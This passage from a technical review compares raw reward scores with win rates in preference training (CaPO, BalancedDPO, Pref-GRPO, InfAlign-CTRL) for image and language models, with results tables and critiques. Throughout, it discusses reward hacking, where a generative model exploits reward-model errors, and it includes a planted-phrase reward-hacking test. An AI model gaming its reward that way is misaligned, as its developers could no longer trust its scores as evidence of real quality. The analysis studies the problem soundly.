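| D | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

A dominates D, and B dominates C. A and B form the upper frontier, and C and D form the lower frontier. Choosing by the average would always pair B with D, so the model would never learn from A, which has the best MPS score.

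Dominance depends only on the order of the images on each reward, so raw scores would give the same frontiers. Converting them to win rates again affects only the target, the difference between the two images' average win rates. For example, if the random draw pairs A with C, the target is −0.05 because C has the higher average, so CaPO slightly favours C, whereas DPO and IPO treat A as the winner because it came from the upper frontier.

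Lee and colleagues compared frontier selection with two alternatives. One adds the win rates and takes the images with the highest and lowest totals. The other trains a separate model on each reward and merges the models by interpolating their weights. The table gives the win rates over SDXL on MPS, VQAScore and VILA, in that order.

| Method | DPO | IPO | CaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed win rates | 57.2 / 52.1 / 71.9 | 57.4 / 51.1 / 66.8 | 61.2 / 52.5 / 75.0 |
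| Merged models | 56.5 / 52.2 / 74.3 | 55.4 / 52.0 / 70.3 | 59.4 / 52.8 / 77.6 |
| Pareto frontiers | 58.1 / 52.9 / 78.6 | 57.8 / 52.0 / 74.4 | 61.2 / 54.6 / 79.2 |

Frontier selection was never worse than summing, and it raised the VILA win rate the most. With CaPO on SD3-M, that rate rose from 57.0% to 69.3%. Merging was more competitive on SD3-M, where it was slightly ahead on MPS (59.4% to 59.0%), but it requires three training runs instead of one.

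VILA may have gained so much because its win rates vary less than those of MPS, so it has little influence when win rates are summed. Dominance does not depend on the size of the differences, so VILA affects which images form the pairs as much as the other rewards do.

Frontier selection also provides many possible pairs per prompt, whereas summing provides only one. This may explain why the SDXL model trained on all three rewards with frontier selection had a higher VQAScore win rate (54.6%) than the model trained on VQAScore alone (53.2%). A fairer test of frontier selection would use the same number of pairs for every method.

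These experiments don't show that win rates combine rewards better than raw scores do, because none of the models were trained using summed raw scores. The version that sums rewards adds win rates, even when it is trained with DPO or IPO.

### Majority votes

A developer can also avoid the problem of different scales by giving each reward model one vote. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) takes image pairs from Pick-a-Pic and ignores the human choices. Four reward models vote on each pair: HPS, PickScore, an aesthetic predictor and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text. The image with more votes becomes the preferred one for DPO training. If the vote is tied, the paper's formula gives the pair no influence on training.

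Voting treats each comparison as a win or a loss, like a hard win rate, and discards the margins. Suppose three reward models give image A a 0.55 probability of beating image B, and a fourth gives it 0.05. A wins the vote three to one, but its average win probability is 0.425, so averaging favours B.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Tamboli and colleagues tested a sum of raw scores. They also tested a sum of scores standardised to have the same average and spread within each batch. The table shows the resulting models' win rates (%) against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5).

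| How the preferred image is chosen | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of standardised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

Differences in scale seem to be a problem. On images from SD1.5, the standard deviation of the aesthetic score is about eight times that of HPS and twelve times that of PickScore, so it largely determines their raw sum. Standardising the scores improved all four results. It also closed most of the gap to the majority vote on HPS and PickScore, but not on CLIP.

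A model trained only on PickScore's choices won 43.8% of comparisons judged by PickScore, so training on a reward sometimes made the model worse on that same reward. This makes differences between single training runs hard to interpret and is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures.

BalancedDPO also replaces the reference model with the current model every 100 steps. Without these updates, the majority-vote model had a win rate of 63.0% on HPS and 47.1% on PickScore, compared with 70.7% and 56.2% for Diffusion-DPO. The majority-vote model was slightly ahead on the other two measures. Voting alone was therefore not clearly better than using human choices, and the large gains appeared only with the updates added.

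### Prompts with different ceilings

The highest reward a good image can get also depends on the prompt. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range and maximum of their ICT scores differed widely from prompt to prompt. They argue that pushing every prompt toward the same high score causes reward hacking, because on some prompts the model can reach that score only by exploiting errors in the reward model.

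The argument needs a correction. The criticised loss is a constant minus the weighted sum of rewards, and the constant has no effect on training. The real problem is that this loss always favours a higher score, however good the image already is.

CaPO avoids this in two ways. It compares images only with others for the same prompt, so a prompt whose images all get low reward scores still has images with high win rates. Its loss also has a finite target, so it penalises gaps that are too large. IPO shares both advantages.

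Ba and colleagues' own method generates 50 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, finds the upper Pareto frontier of their scores, and trains the model to move the scores of new images toward it. Images from the full method beat the original model's on all four rewards at once 17.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best weighted sum of rewards. Two simpler versions that only gave each prompt its own target reached 13.7% and 10.8%, so prompt-specific targets alone made little difference. The full method also uses an AI model to detect and remove reward models that cause defects, and it later updates the frontier during training. Ba and colleagues did not test CaPO.

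### Other choices that affect the results

DPO and IPO, the two methods compared with CaPO, learn which of two images scores higher but not by how much, while CaPO also learns the size of the gap. The results therefore suggest that this size is useful, but raw scores contain it too. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a model trained with the squared loss on raw score gaps. This comparison would have been easy to add, because Lee and colleagues take the squared loss from earlier methods that fit differences in reward.

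IPO is the cleaner comparison because it uses the same squared loss as CaPO, while DPO's loss also has a different shape. The researchers tried three values of β for each method, so the difference between CaPO and IPO is unlikely to be due only to CaPO's smaller average target.

Weighting the loss by noise level, which all three methods do, had a larger effect than the choice of objective. Diffusion training averages the loss over time steps with different amounts of noise. Lee and colleagues give the noisier steps more weight, using a sigmoid function whose midpoint they tuned separately for SDXL and SD3-M. The table compares the effect of this weighting on CaPO with the effect of the objective, all for SDXL with frontier selection.

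| Version | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaPO, all steps weighted equally | 56.5 | 51.8 | 70.8 |
| CaPO, tuned weighting | 61.2 | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| DPO, same tuned weighting | 58.1 | 52.9 | 78.6 |
| IPO, same tuned weighting | 57.8 | 52.0 | 74.4 |

The tuned weighting raised CaPO's VILA win rate by 8.4 percentage points. Switching from DPO to CaPO raised the win rate by only 0.6 points, and switching from IPO to CaPO raised it by 4.8. On SD3-M, the weighting raised the win rate by 13.6 points, and switching from DPO to CaPO raised it by 0.6.

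All three methods used the same weighting, so the weighting alone cannot explain CaPO's lead. But the published tests of different weightings cover only CaPO. If DPO works best with a different weighting, the comparison favours CaPO.

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, also found that such choices matter. They kept the form of the Diffusion-DPO loss but gave more weight to the noisier steps and updated the reference model during training, limiting how far it could move. On SD1.5, these changes raised the average win rate over five reward models from 69.4% to 78.8%, but they added only about one point for two other preference-training methods. A new objective can therefore look much better than DPO because the DPO baseline is poorly tuned.

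### Judging a model by its training reward

Most of the CaPO results are win rates measured with the same reward models that supplied the training scores, and these win rates can rise even if people do not like the images better. Lee and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and kept the one with the highest win rate according to those reward models. For SDXL, they chose the checkpoint using a subset of the prompt collection used for the final tests. All three methods went through the same selection, so it should not favour CaPO in particular, but it may make all the gains look larger than they are.

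Testing with a different reward model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) reports that existing image reward models tend to penalize features of high-quality images. If several reward models share this tendency, their agreement is weak evidence that an image is good.

BalancedDPO has the same problem, because the four reward models that vote on the training pairs also score the results. Tamboli and colleagues also generate five images per prompt and compare only the highest score on each measure, and these scores may come from different images. A model can therefore do well without producing any single image that is good on all four measures. The study includes no human ratings.

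Human ratings of CaPO are much less impressive than its automatic scores. Lee and colleagues showed pairs of images for 200 prompts to Amazon Mechanical Turk raters, five per pair.

| Comparison | Share of human choices for CaPO |
|---|---|
| CaPO against the original SDXL | 54.5% |
| CaPO against Diffusion-DPO | 52.0% |
| CaPO against the original SD3-M | 53.5% |

If all 1,000 judgements in each comparison were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The leads over the original models would then be small but probably real, and the lead over Diffusion-DPO could easily be due to chance. But raters who see the same pair tend to agree, so the true margins are wider. If all five raters always agreed, the margin would be about seven points, and none of the three results would be clearly different from 50%.

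The SDXL model trained with CaPO on all three rewards won 61.2% of comparisons scored by the MPS reward model and 79.2% of those scored by VILA. Because of the gap, a lead of one or two points in automatic win rates is poor evidence that people would prefer one method's images. The gap does not prove reward hacking, since people may care less about the differences that VILA measures. None of the human comparisons compares CaPO with DPO or IPO trained on the same generated images.

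Ba and colleagues provide a clearer example of reward scores disagreeing with human judgement. One of their models, trained on a weighted sum of four rewards, beat the original Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo in 86.0% of comparisons scored by HPS, one of those rewards. In a separate test, people preferred the researchers' final method to this weighted-sum model 79.6% of the time, and to the original 76.3% of the time. People did not compare the weighted-sum model with the original directly, but these results suggest that they liked it no better than the original.

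### Limits of a fixed set of images

Offline training makes reward hacking harder because the model learns only from scores of images that the base model produced. It cannot search for new images that exploit the reward model.

However, the pairs become less relevant as the model changes. In tests on SD1.5, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found that DPO performed worse on a fixed data set than on newly generated pairs, and suggests that new pairs more closely match what the current model produces. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that offline training often converges slowly and leave an online version of CaPO to future work. Once the model regularly makes better images than the best of the original 16, the stored win rates do not directly show which of its new images are best.

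## Win rates within a group of samples in online reinforcement learning

A fixed set of training images becomes less useful as the model improves. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by generating and scoring new images from the current model at every step. GRPO is the most common such method for image models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that have followed Flow-GRPO, the first successful version for visual generation.

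Wang, Li and colleagues developed Pref-GRPO, which uses win rates within each group of images as the reward. They ran a comparison that is missing for CaPO, training one model on raw scores and another on the same scores converted to win rates. The conversion helped a little, but switching to a judge that compares two images directly helped much more.

### One training step

A flow-matching model normally produces the same image every time it starts from the same noise. GRPO needs several different images and the probability of each step that led to them, so Flow-GRPO adds a little fresh noise at every denoising step. Each step then has a probability that training can raise or lower.

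A Pref-GRPO training step begins by generating eight images for one prompt from the same starting noise. A judge model called UnifiedReward-Think picks the better image in every pair, which takes 28 comparisons. Each image's reward is its hard win rate, the share of the other seven images that it beats. GRPO subtracts the group's mean win rate from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the image's advantage, which it applies to every denoising step that produced the image. The update also limits how much the probability of any denoising step can change at once and subtracts a KL penalty.

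If the judge's choices form a consistent ranking, the eight win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Their standard deviation is 0.327, so the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, whether the images are almost identical or very different.

### An opponent that improves with the model

Because the images in a group are compared only with each other, their average win rate is always one half, however much the model improves. A developer therefore can't track progress by watching this reward and needs a separate test. The average raw score at least shows whether the images are improving according to the reward model.

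Training still works, because it depends on differences within the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards that depend on the other samples, such as a bonus for being different from them. It proves that subtracting the group mean changes the objective, so that GRPO reinforces a sample partly for its own reward and partly for lowering the rewards of the others.

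This is a flaw with most such rewards, but it does little harm with win rates. One image's win is another's loss, so both parts push in the same direction. The only side effect is that when a developer adds a second, ordinary reward, the win rate counts 8/7 as much as intended in groups of eight. Gao and colleagues propose a corrected method that credits each sample with its effect on the group's total reward, but the model would learn nothing from it here because the total never changes. Their experiments trained language models on diversity rewards, so the result for win rates is purely theoretical.

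In effect, the model plays against itself, and this allows it to move further from the reference model than a fixed comparison pool would. Suppose scores are continuous and training continues until the model settles. Each output's probability is then proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(u/β), where u is its hard win rate against the current model. The win rates of the current model's own outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives

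KL divergence = 1/(2β) + log(β(1 − e^(−1/β))).

At β = 0.1, training on win rates within a group would give a KL divergence from the reference model of 2.70 nats, compared with 1.30 nats for win rates against a fixed pool of reference outputs. The trained model's median output would rank above 99.3% of the reference model's outputs, compared with 93.1% for the fixed pool. Standardising the win rates would move the model even further from the reference, because dividing them by their standard deviation of 0.327 has the same effect as reducing β from 0.1 to 0.033.

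### The "illusory advantage"

Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking on the way GRPO standardises raw scores. Images for the same prompt often look alike, and a reward model gives them nearly equal scores. The standard deviation is then tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial gaps into large advantages. They call this an "illusory advantage" and show that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. Starting all eight images from the same noise probably adds to the problem, since it makes them more alike.

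*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of four images, scored on how well they match the prompt. The first group scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and the second scores 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The gaps in the second group are a tenth as large and may well be noise, but both groups get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

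However, hard win rates don't solve this. In both groups they are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and standardising them again gives the same four advantages. Wang and colleagues list the larger variance of win rates as their first benefit, but GRPO cancels it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all the raw scores by 100 would also increase their variance without changing the advantages.

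The important quantity is the share of the difference between scores that is noise. Wang and colleagues note that images collapsed sooner under HPSv2 than under UnifiedReward, and that HPSv2's scores vary less within a group. But a smaller spread is expected, because typical images score about 0.3 under HPSv2 and about 3 under UnifiedReward. The two reward models also have different biases, which could explain the earlier collapse just as well.

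Standardising can magnify noise in win rates. If eight images are equally good and the judge guesses, the win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.327 for a consistent ranking. The guesses would therefore have a little over half the influence of a clear ranking, but dividing by the standard deviation gives both the same influence.

The diagnosis also may not fit the models it is supposed to explain. According to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO's code subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. If the two groups in the example made up one batch, the best image in the first group would get an advantage of 1.7, and the best in the second only 0.17. Raw scores would then already give trivial gaps little weight, and converting them to win rates would increase that weight. Wang and colleagues' formula uses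 the standard deviation of each group, but they trained their raw-score models with Flow-GRPO. If they used its code unchanged, the illusory advantage they describe can't have caused the reward hacking they saw.

The two rewards still differ in how they treat extreme scores. With eight images and no ties, the largest possible advantage is 1.53 for a win rate and 2.65 for a raw score. The higher figure occurs when one image scores far above seven others with nearly equal scores. Those seven then each get an advantage of about −0.38, so the model learns almost nothing about which of them is better, whereas win rates would still rank them.

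The same thing happens when one image is a complete failure. Raw scores give it an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven about 0.38 each, so training reinforces even the mediocre ones. With win rates, the worse half of the group always gets negative advantages.

This difference disappears when scores are coarse. If three images score 4 and five score 3, standardised raw scores and standardised win rates are identical, because only two values occur. Such ties may be common with UnifiedReward, which gave both images the same score in 92 of the 202 pairs of clean and defective images that Hong and colleagues used to test reward models. A judge that must choose between two images can separate them even when their scores would be equal.

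### The comparison on FLUX.1-dev

Wang and colleagues compared three rewards by training FLUX.1-dev on the same 5,000 prompts with each: the raw UnifiedReward score, a win rate calculated from those scores, and Pref-GRPO's usual win rate from the pairwise judge.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 22.42 |
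| UnifiedReward, raw score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 |
| UnifiedReward, win rate from scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 |
| Pairwise judge, win rate | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 |

UniGenBench, from the same paper, has 600 prompts with one to five specific requirements each. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks whether each image meets its prompt's requirements.

The conversion alone raised the UniGenBench score by 0.70 points and the GenEval score by 0.85. Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14 and 2.40 points. The conversion therefore accounts for about an eighth of Pref-GRPO's lead over raw scores on UniGenBench, and about a quarter on GenEval. These scores suggest that the judge is the main reason for the improvement, although Wang and colleagues call relative comparison the key stabilising factor.

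The pairwise judge differs from UnifiedReward in at least two ways. It sees both images at once, and it is a different model that reasons before it decides. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences, because no model was trained on single-image scores from UnifiedReward-Think. The improvements were largest on requirements that are hard to check. Compared with training on raw scores, Pref-GRPO raised the score for rendering text from 34.4 to 47.1 and for logical reasoning from 32.1 to 44.1. The score for grammar, which covers features such as negation and pronouns, barely changed. A judge that reads the prompt more carefully could produce this pattern even without win rates.

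The model trained on raw scores scored lower on UnifiedReward than the model trained on win rates from the same scores, and lower than Pref-GRPO, which never used those scores in training. This is surprising because simple reward hacking would have given the raw-score model the highest UnifiedReward score and worse images. Raw-score training therefore seems to have been less effective at raising the score itself, perhaps because outliers made its updates erratic.

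The strongest evidence for converting scores to win rates comes from example images, in which the conversion greatly reduced the darkening that raw UnifiedReward scores caused. The evidence does not include a measurement of brightness across many prompts. Measuring it would be easy, and a large difference would show a benefit that the benchmark scores mostly miss. Raw HPSv2 scores caused a different problem, severe oversaturation from about step 160. Training on HPSv2 also lowered the UniGenBench score to 58.77, below that of the original model, and adding a CLIP score to the reward brought it back up to 61.81.

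Raw scores can still be useful alongside win rates. When Wang and colleagues added a CLIP score to Pref-GRPO, the UniGenBench score rose to 70.02 and the GenEval score to 71.26, but all four measures of image quality fell slightly. They saw no obvious reward hacking in the resulting images.

### Repeated runs, graders and noise

Wang and colleagues report a single training run for each reward, so how much the results depend on the random seed is unknown. Even without training, scores vary between evaluations. The original FLUX.1-dev scores 61.30 on UniGenBench in one of the paper's comparisons and 60.97 in another, a difference about half as large as the gain from the conversion. On grammar, the two evaluations of the same model differ by 1.34 points, more than Pref-GRPO's lead over raw scores. Sun and colleagues report a GenEval score of 0.66 for the original model, about three points higher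 than Wang and colleagues' figure. The gain from the pairwise judge on UniGenBench is well outside this range of variation, but the gain from the conversion is not.

The graders were also involved in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the training prompts, wrote the UniGenBench prompts and graded the results. The two sets of prompts share no items but come from the same procedure, so UniGenBench mainly tests performance on familiar kinds of prompts. All the trained models benefited from this, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. UnifiedReward is also unsuitable as an independent measure, because it supplied the reward for two of the models and is closely related to the judge for the third.

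Pref-GRPO scored highest on GenEval, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, none of which were used in training. On T2I-CompBench, another outside benchmark, it scored 51.85, compared with 50.20 for training on raw UnifiedReward scores and 48.17 for the original model. These results make it unlikely that the improvement only reflects Gemini's preferences.

To check the grader, five annotators judged 400 individual requirements, and Gemini's judgments matched the majority's on 83% of them. Agreement was 90% for style but only 79% for logical reasoning, one of the areas where Pref-GRPO improved most. People did not directly compare the trained models' images, though such a comparison would be particularly valuable given CaPO's modest results with human judges.

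Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakes by the judge by reversing each comparison with a probability of 10% during training. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and the GenEval score from 70.53 to 70.12, but both stayed above those of the models trained on raw reward scores.

A small loss is to be expected. On average, the reversals change a win rate of w to 0.1 + 0.8w. The best image's expected win rate falls from 1 to 0.9 and the worst image's rises from 0 to 0.1, but the order of the expected win rates stays the same, and standardising widens the gaps again. Wang and colleagues did not add noise to the raw scores, so the test shows that Pref-GRPO tolerates random errors, but not whether it tolerates them better than raw scores do. One baseline in this test, which combines HPSv2 and CLIP, has exactly the same scores as HPSv2 alone elsewhere in the paper, probably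 because of a copying error.

### The cost of judging every pair

Calculating win rates from scores takes almost no extra computation, because in a group of eight samples, eight scores are enough for all 28 comparisons. A pairwise judge has to make each comparison separately, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Wang and colleagues measured how long computing rewards took per training step, using four GPUs to train the image model and four more to run the judge.

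| Images per prompt | Raw scores: requests | Raw scores: time | Pairwise judge: requests | Pairwise judge: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

Each step covers four prompts with 28 pairs each, for a total of 112 requests. At 16 images per prompt, the judge handles 7.5 times as many requests as the scoring model but takes only 4.4 times as long, because it processes many of them at once. At the usual group size, four extra seconds per step is a moderate increase for a five-point improvement on UniGenBench.

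The number of requests also shows that the judge compares each pair only once, in one order. Running both orders, the usual way to correct for sensitivity to position, would double the requests to 224 at eight images and 960 at sixteen. Comparing each image with only a few others would take fewer requests but make the win rates noisier.

### Later uses in image and video generation

Several projects adopted Pref-GRPO in 2026. *AesRM* uses it to make videos more attractive, mainly because its reward model already outputs a preference between two videos. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* also uses win rates within a group as the reward. These projects show that the method is practical, but adoption alone doesn't show whether it works better than raw scores.

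*ReinDriveGen* (2026) compares win rates with individual scores as rewards for training a video model to show unusual driving scenes, such as a car rolling over or spinning on the spot. It trains on five scenarios for 200 steps each, once with a model that scores each candidate separately and once with win rates from a pairwise model. Training with separate scores brought limited improvement and sometimes caused visible artifacts, while training with win rates gave the vehicles better shapes, textures and lighting.

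This agrees with the results for FLUX.1-dev but is weaker evidence, because it rests on selected frames from five scenarios and the reward model changed together with the type of reward. Converting the separate scores into win rates would have shown whether the conversion helps by itself. The researchers repeat the argument that standardising amplifies negligible score differences, but that argument applies equally to their win rates if they standardise them in the same way.

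In *Think Before You Score*, a win-rate reward made a reward model's scores drift toward the two ends of the scale. The model writes a list of criteria for each image and then scores it. In training, it scored each image several times in pairs where the better image was known. At first, the researchers rewarded each score for the better image by its average Bradley–Terry probability of beating the worse image's scores, and each score for the worse image by its average probability of losing to the better image's scores. This is a soft win rate applied to scores instead of images. The scores drifted because a wider gap between the two images' scores always earned more reward.

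They solved this by giving a fixed reward once a score was far enough from the other image's average, which removed the incentive to widen the gap further. The resulting reward model picked the preferred image in 71.2% of pairs on one benchmark and 67.9% on another, up from 70.1% and 65.8% before this stage of training. A hard win rate would also have given no extra reward for wider gaps once the order was right.

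### Remedies that keep raw scores

If standardising within each group is the problem, a developer can change it directly. Sun and colleagues subtract the group mean from each raw score and raise the size of the difference to a power above 1, keeping its sign:

A_i = sign(d_i) × |d_i|^(1+γ), where d_i = r_i − the group's mean score.

They then divide by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's. In their example with γ = 1, the group with the narrower gaps gets advantages a hundred times smaller than the other group's, so differences that are probably noise have almost no effect.

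This reduces the influence of small gaps, as Wang and colleagues intended, but it increases the influence of large ones, whereas win rates reduce it. If one of eight images scores far above the rest, its ordinary advantage is seven times as large as each of the others', and setting γ = 1 raises that ratio to 49. This helps if large gaps are usually genuine, but hurts if they are usually errors.

Sun and colleagues tested the method against DanceGRPO, another version of GRPO for image models, using a combination of HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores as the reward. On FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the new method raised it slightly to 0.67. On long prompts from an updated version of UniGenBench, the original model scored 69.22, DanceGRPO 65.72 and the new method 68.32. The new method therefore mainly prevented damage. The two methods differ in both the power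 and the standard deviation, so it is not clear which change helped, but the comparison shows that a raw-score method can avoid most of the harm without capping extremes.

A second approach limits the KL penalty to suspicious images. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that penalising every image slows learning, since most rewards are not misleading. They estimate how suspicious an image is by comparing its hard win rates within the batch under different reward models:

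uncertainty = win rate under the training reward − average win rate under two other reward models.

For example, an image of a shop sign might have perfectly legible text but a blurry background. If it beats 95% of the batch on text recognition, but only 30% on an aesthetic predictor and 40% on ImageReward, its uncertainty is 0.60. The KL penalty applies to this image, but not to one that does well on all three measures. The model still trains on the raw text recognition score. The win rates only put the three reward models on a common scale, and for that purpose it matters less that they lose information about score gaps.

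He and colleagues found that penalising about 10% of the images, those with the highest uncertainty, was enough to prevent reward hacking. Their method also updates the reference model regularly and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest. The method can only detect errors that the other reward models do not share. In Hong and colleagues' test, ImageReward preferred the clean image in 133 of 202 pairs, but the aesthetic predictor preferred the defective one more often than not, so together they are an unreliable check for distorted objects.

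He et al. also criticise Pref-GRPO for the computation it requires and because it works only with preference-based reward models. Both criticisms apply to the pairwise judge, but any score can be converted to a win rate with little computation, as was done for the second model in the FLUX.1-dev comparison. For a reward with only two values, such as whether the text is correct, the conversion makes no difference after standardisation.

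A third approach is to improve the reward itself, which can correct biases that win rates only limit. Hong and colleagues added their reward for images without visible defects to five existing training setups for Janus-Pro-1B, a small image model. Realism rose in all five, by 0.06 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining HPS with an object detector, without the new reward, raised realism by only 0.03 over HPS alone. However, the new reward lowered the aesthetic score in three of the five setups.

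*SoliReward* (2025) adds pairs of equally good videos to the comparisons used to train a video reward model. If every pair has a winner and a loser, the reward model keeps widening the gap between their scores and may give a few outputs extremely high scores, which a generative model then exploits. The added pairs teach the reward model to give similar scores to videos of similar quality. This method tries to prevent extremely high scores, whereas win rates reduce their influence during training.

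A better scoring model can also produce large improvements without converting scores to win rates. *Think Before You Score* uses a reward model that rates each image separately, and trains FLUX.1-dev directly on those scores with Flow-GRPO. The table compares GenEval results for FLUX.1-dev across three studies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UnifiedReward, raw score | 62.9 | 67.3 |
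| Wang and colleagues | UnifiedReward, win rate from scores | 62.9 | 68.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairwise judge, win rate | 62.9 | 70.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP, DanceGRPO | 66 | 54 |
| Sun and colleagues | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP, reshaped advantages | 66 | 67 |
| *Think Before You Score* | Scores after written criteria | 66 | 73 |

The studies used different prompts and training settings, so small differences between their results mean little. But training on the raw scores in the last row gave a gain of about 7 points, close to the 7.6 points for Pref-GRPO. Both rewards come from models that reason about an image before judging it. Results with raw scores ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 7, depending on the reward model and the training method, but converting the same scores to win rates changed the result by less than one point.

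## Comparisons in language models

Experiments on language models compare raw scores and win rates more directly than experiments on image models do, but the results conflict. Training on win rates did better in two sets of PPO experiments and had no consistent advantage in a third.

### A hundred stored responses per prompt

Balashankar and colleagues' method, InfAlign-CTRL, converts each reward score into a hard win rate against 100 stored responses from the reference model, optionally applies a further function to it, and then trains with PPO. They first tested the method without the optional function on three tasks: giving helpful answers, giving harmless answers, and summarizing Reddit posts. The first two tasks used dialogue data from Anthropic. For each task, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model based on PaLM-2 S, a small version of PaLM 2.

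One baseline used the same reward model and PPO but kept the raw scores, so it isolates the effect of converting them to win rates. The other baselines were IPO and two methods that imitate best-of-N sampling. The researchers varied β from 0.01 to 0.09 and plotted each method's win rate against its KL divergence. This is fairer than comparing methods at the same β, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward.

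On helpfulness and harmlessness, training on win rates gave a better win rate for a given KL divergence than training on raw scores or the other baselines. On summarisation, it matched the best baseline. The paper shows these results as curves without exact figures and describes the overall improvement as slight.

The model trained on win rates also received higher average helpfulness scores from the judge than the model trained on raw scores. This is surprising, because perfect training on raw scores would give the highest average score from the training reward model at any given KL divergence. Perhaps the raw-score model exploited errors in the reward model that the judge did not share, or perhaps PPO works better when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

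The judge was a reward model based on PaLM-2 M, a larger version of PaLM 2, and it agreed with human choices in 76% to 78% of pairs. That is respectable, since human raters in earlier studies often agreed with each other less than 77% of the time on these tasks. However, the judge and the training reward model learned from the same data sets, so the test would not reveal a bias they shared, such as favouring long answers.

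GRPO achieved a similar ordinary win rate in a restricted comparison. It also had 100 responses per prompt, but they all came from a fixed model, and training made only two passes through the data instead of about 80. GRPO subtracted each prompt's average from the raw scores, which removes differences between prompts that PPO's critic would otherwise have to learn. Much of the gain over PPO with raw scores may therefore come from comparing responses to the same prompt, which doesn't require win rates.

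Balashankar and colleagues estimate that the stored responses account for 29% of total training time. They base this on 100 forward passes per prompt for the responses, compared with 80 training passes that each take about three times as long.

### A reward-hacking test without a trained model

Balashankar and colleagues also claim that the conversion reduces reward hacking. To test this, they added "Sure" to the start of preferred answers in the helpfulness data, and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in the harmlessness data. A reward model trained on this data could learn to reward the phrase rather than the quality of the answer. In the test data, the phrase appeared in the rejected answers instead. The calibrated reward models gave the preferred answer the higher score more often than the uncalibrated ones did.

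The conversion alone can't explain much of this result, because it never reverses the order of two scores. It can turn a wrong choice into a tie, when both answers beat the same stored responses, but not into a correct one. Some of the improvement could come from how the test counts ties, or from differences in training between the two kinds of reward model.

The test also doesn't involve training a language model on the rewards, so it provides little evidence about reward hacking during training. The PPO experiments by Fu and colleagues are more relevant, and in them soft win rates did far better than raw scores. But training with raw scores failed completely, so the comparison doesn't show which reward is better when both training runs work.

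### Rewards for models that get several attempts

Developers often generate several answers and keep the best one, which makes the ordinary win rate, based on single answers, the wrong goal. Suppose model A's answers always rank at the 90th percentile of the reference model's answers, while half of model B's rank at the 60th percentile and half at the 99th. Model A has the higher win rate, 90% compared with 80%. But if each model, including the reference model, generates four answers and keeps the best, B beats the reference model 91% of the time and A only 66%.

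Balashankar and colleagues prove that the best model for any such procedure is also the solution to ordinary KL-penalised training with a suitably transformed reward. For best-of-N, the slope of this reward at a hard win rate of u is

N² × (u × F(u))^(N−1),

where F(u) is the share of the trained model's outputs with win rates below u. With N = 4, the slope is 16 at the top and at most 0.25 at the median, so nearly all the incentive is to improve the very best outputs.

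F depends on the model that training is supposed to produce, so the researchers find F by repeated calculation. They also show that the exponentials e^(5u) for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4 come close. Because hard win rates are evenly spread for every prompt, a developer can calculate how well a function will work without training a language model.

The same approach can protect against attackers who generate many answers and pick the most harmful one. Because the worst answer matters in this case, the researchers use −e^(−10u), which rises steeply when u is low.

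Training with the exponential reward improved the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation over the best competing method. The worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness improved by up to 5%. The gains on helpfulness and summarisation were larger with 32 answers instead of four. The exponential reward also did better when the model kept generating answers until one exceeded the reference model's 85th percentile, up to a limit of 32.

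The competing methods all train models to give good single answers, so these gains mainly show the benefit of training a model for the way it will be used. They do not measure the benefit of converting scores to win rates.

### One opponent at a time

Zhang and Ranganath tested a wider range of objectives on Pythia-2.8b, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. For each data set, they trained a judge and used it to relabel all the preference pairs and, later, to measure win rates.

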